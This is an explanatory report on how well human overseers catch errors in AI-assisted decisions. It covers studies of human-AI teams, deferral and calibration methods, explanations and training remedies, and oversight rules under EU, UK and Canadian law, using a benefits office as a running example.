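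Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The two tasks fit this explanation. If the errors were unrelated, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so people working with the AI could have beaten the AI alone on both tasks. They achieved most of that possible improvement with birds and none with reviews. But who was better at each task wasn't randomized, so other differences between the tasks could contribute.

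The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost performance when they chose between given options (*g* = −0.27), which is what most overseers do. When they created something, such as text or an image, the average was positive (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results it was not clearly different from zero. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was also positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

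Results in medicine are similar. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay that cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay argues that physicians who correct an AI will probably make its results worse. The review only partly supports that prediction, because physicians can fail to improve an AI's results without making them worse, but the losses in the 2024 meta-analysis are consistent with it. Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases. One of its four authors runs a health company, Curai Health, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

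The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* is more positive. Most of the 140 studies it covers reported benefits for teams of people and AI, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and seldom followed patients' outcomes. A benefit over clinicians alone also doesn't establish complementarity, because the team must outperform the AI alone too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, but called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

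Better AI has not removed the problem so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

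The second of these figures is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, but remains clearly negative. Pairs did better where people and AI had divided the work. The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, because they compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons. The agents may also have made mistakes that checks of only 30 papers at each stage did not reveal.

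Some pairs succeed even though the average result is a loss. The quiz teams described earlier gave a correct final answer to 81.7% of the discussion questions. Their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two AI agents to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. The question writers had chosen questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, so the test favoured teamwork.

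The agents' stated confidence had little to do with the teams' success. Gor and colleagues found that when people and AI disagreed, picking the answer with the higher AI confidence was little better than chance. The teams instead learned by keeping track of how both agents did, with quick feedback on every question. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

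### Machines that learn when to hand over

A department can also train the machine on the joint record. In a method called learning to defer, a system learns whether to decide each case itself or pass it to a person. It trains on the details of past cases, the person's answers and the right answers, so it can learn where this person tends to be right and the machine tends to be wrong. If the official is better at self-employed income and the system is better at payslips, the system will learn to send the self-employed cases to the official.

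This differs from passing on every case the machine is unsure about. If the machine and the official are both poor at predicting next year's freelance earnings, handing over those claims uses up the official's time without improving the decisions. The official may also be better at judging some claims that the machine is quite confident about.

The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed a simpler way to divide the work. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI in a study by his group outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight.

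This may well work for chest X-rays, but a hospital should test it against a joint record before relying on it. If the department let the system decide the claims on which it reports 90% confidence and the official decide the rest, they would get 20 of the 30 claims right, one fewer than either would alone.

Even with perfect training, deferral can only choose between the two parties' answers, so it can't correct the six claims on which both wrongly say "yes". At best, it gets 22 of the 30 claims right, compared with 28 for a rule that can overrule both. The training data also go out of date. Once the system decides payslip claims by itself, the official stops answering them, and the department can no longer tell whether the official has become better at them than the system. Sending a small random share of claims to both would keep the data current.

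### Does the person know anything the machine doesn't?

Before a department collects all this, it can test whether its officials have anything to add. Rohan Alur and colleagues developed such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). It checks whether an expert's predictions still carry information about the outcome after accounting for all the inputs available to the algorithm.

Suppose a department finds 40 pairs of claims in which only one claim turned out to be faulty, but the data for both look the same to the system. The system can only guess which one is faulty. If the official had rated the faulty claim as more suspicious in 28 of the 40 pairs, the official would very likely be using something the system lacks, such as a telephone call, because guessing does that well less than 1% of the time.

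Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency physicians who assessed patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The physicians used information that a standard risk score did not include. Comparing only the accuracy of the physicians and the score might not reveal this.

Exact matches are rare in complicated data such as X-rays. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore sort cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome to any useful degree. Within each group, they use past cases to work out how the expert's judgement relates to the outcome, and they use that judgement only if the two are related.

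Suppose 100 claims look alike to every available model, and half of them are faulty. A model can do no better than give each claim a 50% probability of being faulty, for an average squared error of 0.25. An official marks 50 of the claims as suspicious, and 35 of those are faulty. The department can then give the marked claims a probability of 70% and the others 30%, which reduces the error to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction in squared error is at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. The covariance here is 0.10, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.04, which matches the fall from 0.25 to 0.21.

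In a test of the method on chest X-rays, the algorithms were more accurate than the radiologists on average. But for nearly 30% of patients, human judgement could improve on the algorithm's prediction, and the method could identify these patients in advance. Human judgement also helped a lot in cases where several algorithms agreed. An office that skips human review whenever its models agree may therefore be skipping it in cases where the models all miss the same thing.

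### Information that changes nothing

A person can know more than the machine without changing any decision. Suppose the system gives a claim a 10% chance of being faulty. After reading the file, the official will raise this to 35% one time in six and lower it to 5% otherwise. If paying a faulty claim and stopping a sound one do equal harm, the department should stop the payment only when the chance of a fault is above 50%. Neither of the official's estimates is that high, so the payment goes ahead either way.

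If a missed fault did three times as much harm as a wrongly stopped payment, the department should stop the payment whenever the chance of a fault is above 25%. The same reading would then change the decision one time in six. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) defines the value of consulting a person as the loss from keeping the machine's decision after hearing from the person, averaged over everything the person might say. This value is zero if nothing the person could say would change the best decision.

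They tested how much this matters by pairing an AI with five radiologists, who read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a false alarm and a missed condition counted equally, a radiologist's opinion tended to be worth more in cases where it added more information. The correlation was positive in all 25 combinations and averaged 0.48. When a false alarm counted five times as much, the radiologist's opinion had no value in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even in the tenth of cases where radiologist and AI disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion would have changed the best decision less than 3% of the time.

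They took the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, which is weaker than a confirmed diagnosis.

 

The same experiment compared ways of choosing which fifth of the images a radiologist should review. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, choosing images by the expected value of consulting the radiologist raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. Choosing the images closest to the AI's decision threshold raised it by 14.4 points, and choosing those where the radiologist would probably add most information raised it by 9.2. A system that learned when to defer raised it by 7.0 points, about the same as a random choice, but it had only a few hundred images to learn from, and another version came closer. When one kind of mistake counted more than the other, the method of Shah and colleagues had little or no advantage over choosing images near the decision threshold.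 A department without a detailed joint record could therefore start by reviewing the claims closest to the point where the decision would change.

### Fitting the machine's confidence to the person's

A department can change what the machine's confidence means instead of changing who decides. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) starts with how a sensible person uses two probabilities, their own and the machine's. For example, an official who pays a claim when they and the system are both 70% sure of it will also pay when both are 80% sure.

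This sensible habit can be a mistake even when the probabilities are calibrated. Among the 30 claims, half the claimants are entitled when both parties say 40%, but none are when both say 60%. That reversal does no damage, because paying and refusing are equally good when half are entitled. But suppose three-quarters were entitled when both said 40% and only a quarter when both said 60%. The best policy would then be to pay at 40% and refuse at 60%, which no sensible official would try. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this can happen even when the machine is perfectly calibrated.

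They call the machine's confidence aligned with the person's if the chance of a "yes" never falls when one's confidence in "yes" rises and the other's does not fall. At least one of the best policies then always involves trusting higher numbers more. A department can align the two by recalibrating the system separately for each level of the official's confidence. On the 30 claims, when the official says 90%, the system's 60% would become 100% and its 40% would become 0%. An official who followed the recalibrated numbers would get 28 claims right, but would have to state their own confidence first because the system's number depends on it.

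The gain was much smaller in an experiment with real people. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. For one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that the players' impressions clashed with the AI's confidence.

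Players whose first guess was poor ended up with the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned group. The researchers created the difference in alignment by changing which cards people saw. A department can't do that with claims, but it can refit the machine's scores. When the researchers refitted the scores for the badly aligned group, players chose the better colour only about two points more often, and the evidence for this gain was strong only where the first guess had been right. Refitting had reduced the worst misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, so a better fit might achieve more.

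Alignment may also make the machine easier to learn to use. If an official uses four levels of confidence and the system uses 25, there are 100 combinations, and without alignment the official may have to learn the best decision for each one separately. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves a version of this. Without alignment, the avoidable loss over *T* cases, with *h* levels of human confidence and *m* levels of machine confidence, grows at least in proportion to √(*h* × *m* × *T*) in the hardest situations. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps the loss to the order of √(*h* × *T* × log *T*), which does not depend on the number of machine levels.

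The proof assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every case, whichever decision they made. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive will usually learn the right answer. The benefit official seldom will, so the department would have to supply the answers by having experienced staff decide a sample of claims again.

The sample has to be repeated, because working with the system may change the official's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people whose confidence drifted towards the AI's, and away from their own accuracy, accepted fewer of its correct predictions. The drift also made it harder for a fixed mechanism to combine their answers with the AI's. If an official who would once have been 60% sure of a judgment is 80% sure after a year of working with a confident machine, scores fitted to their earlier confidence will no longer suit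 them, even if the machine has not changed.

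## What makes overseers better at judging when to intervene?

A department can also leave the machine's scores unchanged and try to make its officials better reviewers. The best remedies raise officials' sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the machine's wrong decisions from its right ones. Others only lower the criterion for overriding, so officials override more often. That helps only if they were overriding too few decisions.

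### Explaining the machine's answer

An explanation can raise sensitivity if it gives the official something to check. Suppose the benefit system stops a payment and gives the reason "March earnings: £1,900". The official opens the payslip, sees £190, and finds the error in a few seconds.

The best-known test of explanations, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), was less encouraging. In its experiments, 1,626 people either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered the law-school admission questions mentioned earlier. The AI was about as accurate as an average person in every task. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had most influenced the answer.

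On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the highlighting got 88%. No kind of explanation, even one written by a researcher, was significantly better than showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions, but about five points more accurate on the book reviews. In two of the three tasks, then, the explanations mainly shifted people's criterion, so that they accepted more of the AI's answers whether right or wrong.

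Bansal and colleagues also showed people the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they didn't become significantly more accurate.

Explanations had a similar effect outside the laboratory. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals, and written explanations made them rely more on the AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that recommendations without explanations brought the evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts, but adding explanations removed this improvement. When the AI explained why a proposal should fail, evaluators let through fewer weak proposals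 but rejected substantially more good ones.

The form of the explanation may matter. In the quiz tournament described earlier, Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up a wrong answer 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the teams tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, which were not the features that predicted whether the AI was right.

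Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

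| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the step-by-step gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues think that reasoning in steps helped radiologists judge the advice, while a list of five seemed complete and discouraged them from thinking of anything else.

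Some of the 12.2 points must come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the researchers looked only at patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps had no significant benefit. Radiologists got 94.0% of these cases right with the steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis only. Radiologists who saw the steps also agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence against long lists of options, but weaker evidence that step-by-step reasoning raises sensitivity.

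### Explanations nobody reads

An explanation on a separate screen helps only if the overseer opens it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and allocate real $10,000 loans with help from an AI's predictions. About 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. The explanations would have changed some decisions, because people were more likely to override the AI when they saw that it had penalised borrowers for being non-white or female.

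People whose bonus depended on repayment looked at the scores more than others and at the explanations less. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so they were probably skipping the explanations to avoid an uncomfortable discovery rather than to save themselves reading. A department that pays its officials by the number of files they clear may give them a similar reason to avoid explanations.

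In a second experiment, people didn't realise when an explanation would be useful. An AI had rated a borrower as high-risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, they could discount the rating. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan led them through this reasoning.

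An official with a "broken leg" fact is in the same position. They know the £3,000 was a payroll error, and they need to know whether the system stopped the payment because of it. The department should put the reason for stopping the payment on the main screen, beside the document it came from, rather than rely on officials to ask for it.

### Showing how reliable the machine is

A notice that the benefit system gets 90% of claims right is the same on every file, so it can't help an official tell which decisions are wrong. At best, it helps them set their overall criterion for intervening. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs, in a study with 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which the paper describes as the usual practice, did not improve people's decisions. Showing them how the AI had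 performed on similar earlier cases did improve them, particularly when the AI was confident but wrong. The participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the system any better.

An invented example shows why a record on similar cases can help so much. Suppose the system makes 700 identity checks, of which 2% are wrong, and 300 estimates of self-employed income, of which 30% are wrong, for a total of 104 errors. An official with a d′ of 1.53, like the overseer described earlier, who knows only the overall error rate can reduce these to about 90 at best, if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. An official with the same d′ who knows both error rates will override an identity check only on overwhelming evidence but an income estimate on fairly modest evidence, which leaves about 71 errors.

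Displayed confidence also varies from file to file. In each set of 50 reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was more confident about, but on only 18 of the other 25. Its raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers had to correct them first. The confidence of the quiz agents described earlier was a much poorer guide. A department should therefore check a confidence score against results before displaying it. To display a record on similar cases, the department needs known answers for each kind of case, and a record based on ten claims would mislead officials.

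### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who sees the machine's answer first may never form their own. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, and it identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. One design made people answer before they saw the suggestion, another hid the suggestion until they asked for it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds.

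When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people with an ordinary explanation followed its choice 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost with ordinary explanations.

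Across all the meals, however, people with a forcing design were hardly more accurate, at 57% compared with 56%. The averages imply that they were less accurate when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. This suggests a lower criterion and a modest gain in sensitivity. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the correct answers people lost by rejecting good advice roughly cancelled out those they gained by rejecting bad advice.

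People least liked the designs that worked best. Those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. The designs also take time, since a 30-second wait on each of 100 files adds 50 minutes to the day.

Later results are mixed. Answering first did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound trial when the AI broke down, and the quiz teams answered first but often kept a wrong answer when one of the AI agents agreed with it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software improved physicians' accuracy if they saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference if they saw them afterwards. Committing to an answer first may make people less likely to follow any advice, good or bad, so it is most promising where the machine is not much more accurate than the official.

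### A traffic light for doubtful advice

After their earlier trial of flawed advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work with or without a nudge, a small change in how the advice appeared. All diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

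The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

This is one of the more promising results, though the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The 7.6-point gain covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice or did both. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would average about 15 points on those cases.

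The traffic light is also more than a "nudge". A general reminder to be careful could only move the criterion, but a red light on a particular case adds information, because three other models have assessed the recommendation. Going by Gurney and colleagues' result, the traffic light probably did more than the benchmark score, but the trial tested them only together. How well the light would work on natural errors is uncertain, because other models may easily notice a mistake that a researcher inserted, yet share one that ChatGPT makes by itself. If they share it, the physician would see a green light on a wrong diagnosis.

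### Practising on planted errors

Airport screeners practise with threat image projection, in which software inserts a fake image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners regularly see threats they might otherwise never meet, and they get the quick, unambiguous feedback that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition needs. The airport also learns what share of the fake threats each screener catches.

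Laboratory work suggests that such practice mainly changes the criterion. In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets missed many of them because they used a stricter criterion, not because their sensitivity was lower. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better criterion after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

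A lower criterion suits an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, but it could do harm in a benefits office. Suppose the system gets 1% of decisions wrong and the department plants an error in another 2% of files. An official with a d′ of 1.53 who adjusts sensibly to the higher error rate would catch about 7 real errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 1, but would also overturn about 12 correct decisions instead of 1. The department could reduce this effect by telling officials how often real errors occur and showing them their false alarms as well as their misses.

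Feedback can also raise sensitivity if officials learn from the planted errors what real ones look like. An official who reviews 60 files a day, with one planted error in every 50 files, would see about six a week and spend only 2% of their time on them. After four months, the department would have about 100 results for that official. The department also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant.

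### Training people on a system's failures

Training can show officials how a particular system goes wrong before they rely on it. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who managed a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. More checking should raise sensitivity, because the person has more evidence about each case, but it takes time.

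Telling people about a limitation can also affect their trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI that classifies skin lesions. Only one introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. It showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Judging 15 predictions did not by itself improve people's calibration, unsurprisingly, since they never learned the correct diagnoses. The experiment measured ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have intervened at the right times.

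General courses on AI are a weaker safeguard. The physicians in both of Qazi and colleagues' trials had AI training, yet wrong advice still misled many of them in the first trial. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so the training may have helped somewhat. A morning reviewing 30 real claims that the system got wrong, sorted by cause, would probably help the benefit official more than a lecture on automation bias.

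People respond slowly even to good feedback. The quiz teams made 73% of their decisions to mute an AI agent later than the best moment. An official may likewise need to see the system misread several payslips before checking that kind of claim more closely, so training should start with the system's most common failures.

### Second readers

A department can have an official and the machine decide separately, and call in a second official only if they disagree. The second official also decides without seeing the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues call this a hybrid confirmation tree. They estimated how well it would work from the ten datasets described earlier, which hold more than 41,000 human judgements. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the machine's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

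The second reader's skill matters a lot. People in the least accurate third did 17 points better with a highly accurate second reader than with AI advice, but about one point worse with an inaccurate one. In the hotel-review data, where people were right only 51% of the time, the tree sometimes did worse than AI advice with an explanation. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as second readers, since they are needed for only a minority of cases. The first person and the AI still disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At four minutes per file, second readings would add 53 to 118 minutes of work for every 60 files.

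The method also lets more of the machine's errors through. The person and the AI disagreed on about 34 of a typical 100 cases. The AI was right on 21 of those and wrong on 13.

| | People with AI advice | With a second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 34% of 21 cases | 71% of 21 cases |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% of 13 cases | 47% of 13 cases |
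| Disagreements resolved correctly | About 17 or 18 | About 21 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, since these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 with advice and 0.48 with a second reader. Nearly all the benefit came from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. On these averages, following the AI in every disagreement would also have resolved 21 correctly, without a second reader. The results varied between datasets, but a department should compare the tree with the machine alone before paying for it. The tree does have the advantage that at least one person reaches each final decision independently of the machine.

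### Fewer files, chosen better

Evidence on workload is thinner. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) examines a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when they were mentally tired. Judging officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made soft information more valuable but also worsened the effect of fatigue. The findings come from company records rather than a trial of smaller caseloads, so other differences between busy and quiet periods may explain part of them.

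Shorter spells of work are one response to fatigue. European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review when bags arrive without a pause. A department could also halve each official's caseload, but it would then either need twice as many officials or leave half the decisions unreviewed.

Leaving decisions unreviewed adds few errors if the department chooses them well. In the earlier example, the system made 14 errors in 700 identity checks, and even an official with the best criterion would reduce that number by less than one on balance. If the department stopped reviewing those checks, the official would have 13 minutes for each of the 300 income estimates instead of four. If the extra time raised the official's d′ from 1.53 to 2.5, total errors would fall from about 71 to 42 with no increase in staff. Errors would also be common in the files the official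 still saw, which should make it easier to stay alert.

To do this, the department needs only a record of which kinds of decision go wrong and which of those errors officials can find, not a machine that learns when to defer. The department should still send officials a small random sample of identity checks, in case an update makes the system worse at them.

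## What do laws require of overseers, and does anyone test them?

EU law may not allow a benefits office to stop reviewing identity checks to give its officials more time for income estimates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Stopping a payment because someone failed an identity check surely has such an effect. A person has to take part in the decision unless an exception applies, for example where national law authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected.

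The article doesn't specify how large that part must be. Read literally, it might allow an official to press "accept" on every file without opening any. The EU's data protection authorities reject this reading in their guidance, which requires more than a "token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 Parliament replaced it with rules for decisions that have no "meaningful human involvement".

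Whether a decision counts as automated depends on what the official does with the file, which regulators can't easily observe. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the machine too often. This is a poor test because someone reviewing an accurate machine's decisions may do best by rarely overriding them.

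### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the overseer. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

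None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A French benefits agency that installs a system in 2027 could have until 2030 to comply.

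The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The 2026 amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to support it.

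Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute, since the physicians misled by wrong ChatGPT advice had all taken a course on evaluating such advice critically. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not intervene where this would increase risks or make the system perform worse. The final Act leaves out this limit and gives overseers the power to override without requiring anyone to check whether their overrides do more good than harm.

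For decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, the 2021 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required federal agencies to include specific points for human intervention and to have a person make the final decision. An agency could meet the second requirement with an official who always agreed with the system.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that deal with human oversight of government algorithms, and found three kinds of requirement.

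| Requirement | Number of policies | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Token human involvement may be enough to avoid them |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to override algorithms badly |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The policies don't define it, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

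Most laws of the first kind let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right.

Ten of the 14 policies on discretion concern risk scores in American courts and child protection. The developers and agencies behind these scores present staff's freedom to override them as a safeguard. But Green cites evidence that people often follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

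Policies that call for "meaningful" input usually require overseers to have the authority to disagree, to understand the algorithm, and to weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green argues that most overseers in high-stakes settings already have this authority but use it poorly, that explanations often increase trust in wrong answers, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

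Green's second charge is that oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries about accuracy still apply if the score is allowed to change one.

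Oversight also gives managers and vendors someone to blame, which is consistent with Elish's idea of crumple zones. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm. Some uses would be banned, and the more a decision depends on individual judgement, the stronger the case for leaving it to people. An agency that planned to have people work with an algorithm would have to show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests cheap tests on members of the public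 first, then tests on the staff who will do the work. None of the policies in the survey required such a test.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

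### How good is Green's case?

Some overseers help, including the Colorado social workers and about one bail judge in ten. Green published before either result appeared, and the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. But the proposal depends only on the weaker claim that institutions can't assume oversight works, which the evidence strongly supports.

A second reply is that oversight fails because institutions set it up badly. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a dozen mistaken assumptions, such as that a system will refer unusual cases to a person or that overseers know when to step in, and illustrates them with real failures. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the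 result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of benefits, but many sent them without proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices.

The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, the freedom to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers often lacked the freedom, and Robodebt's targets gave staff the wrong intentions. An institution can fix both problems. But the physicians in the heart-sound trial could reject the AI's answer without penalty and still accepted many wrong ones. Good working conditions remove some causes of failure, but the institution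 still has to check whether its overseers catch errors.

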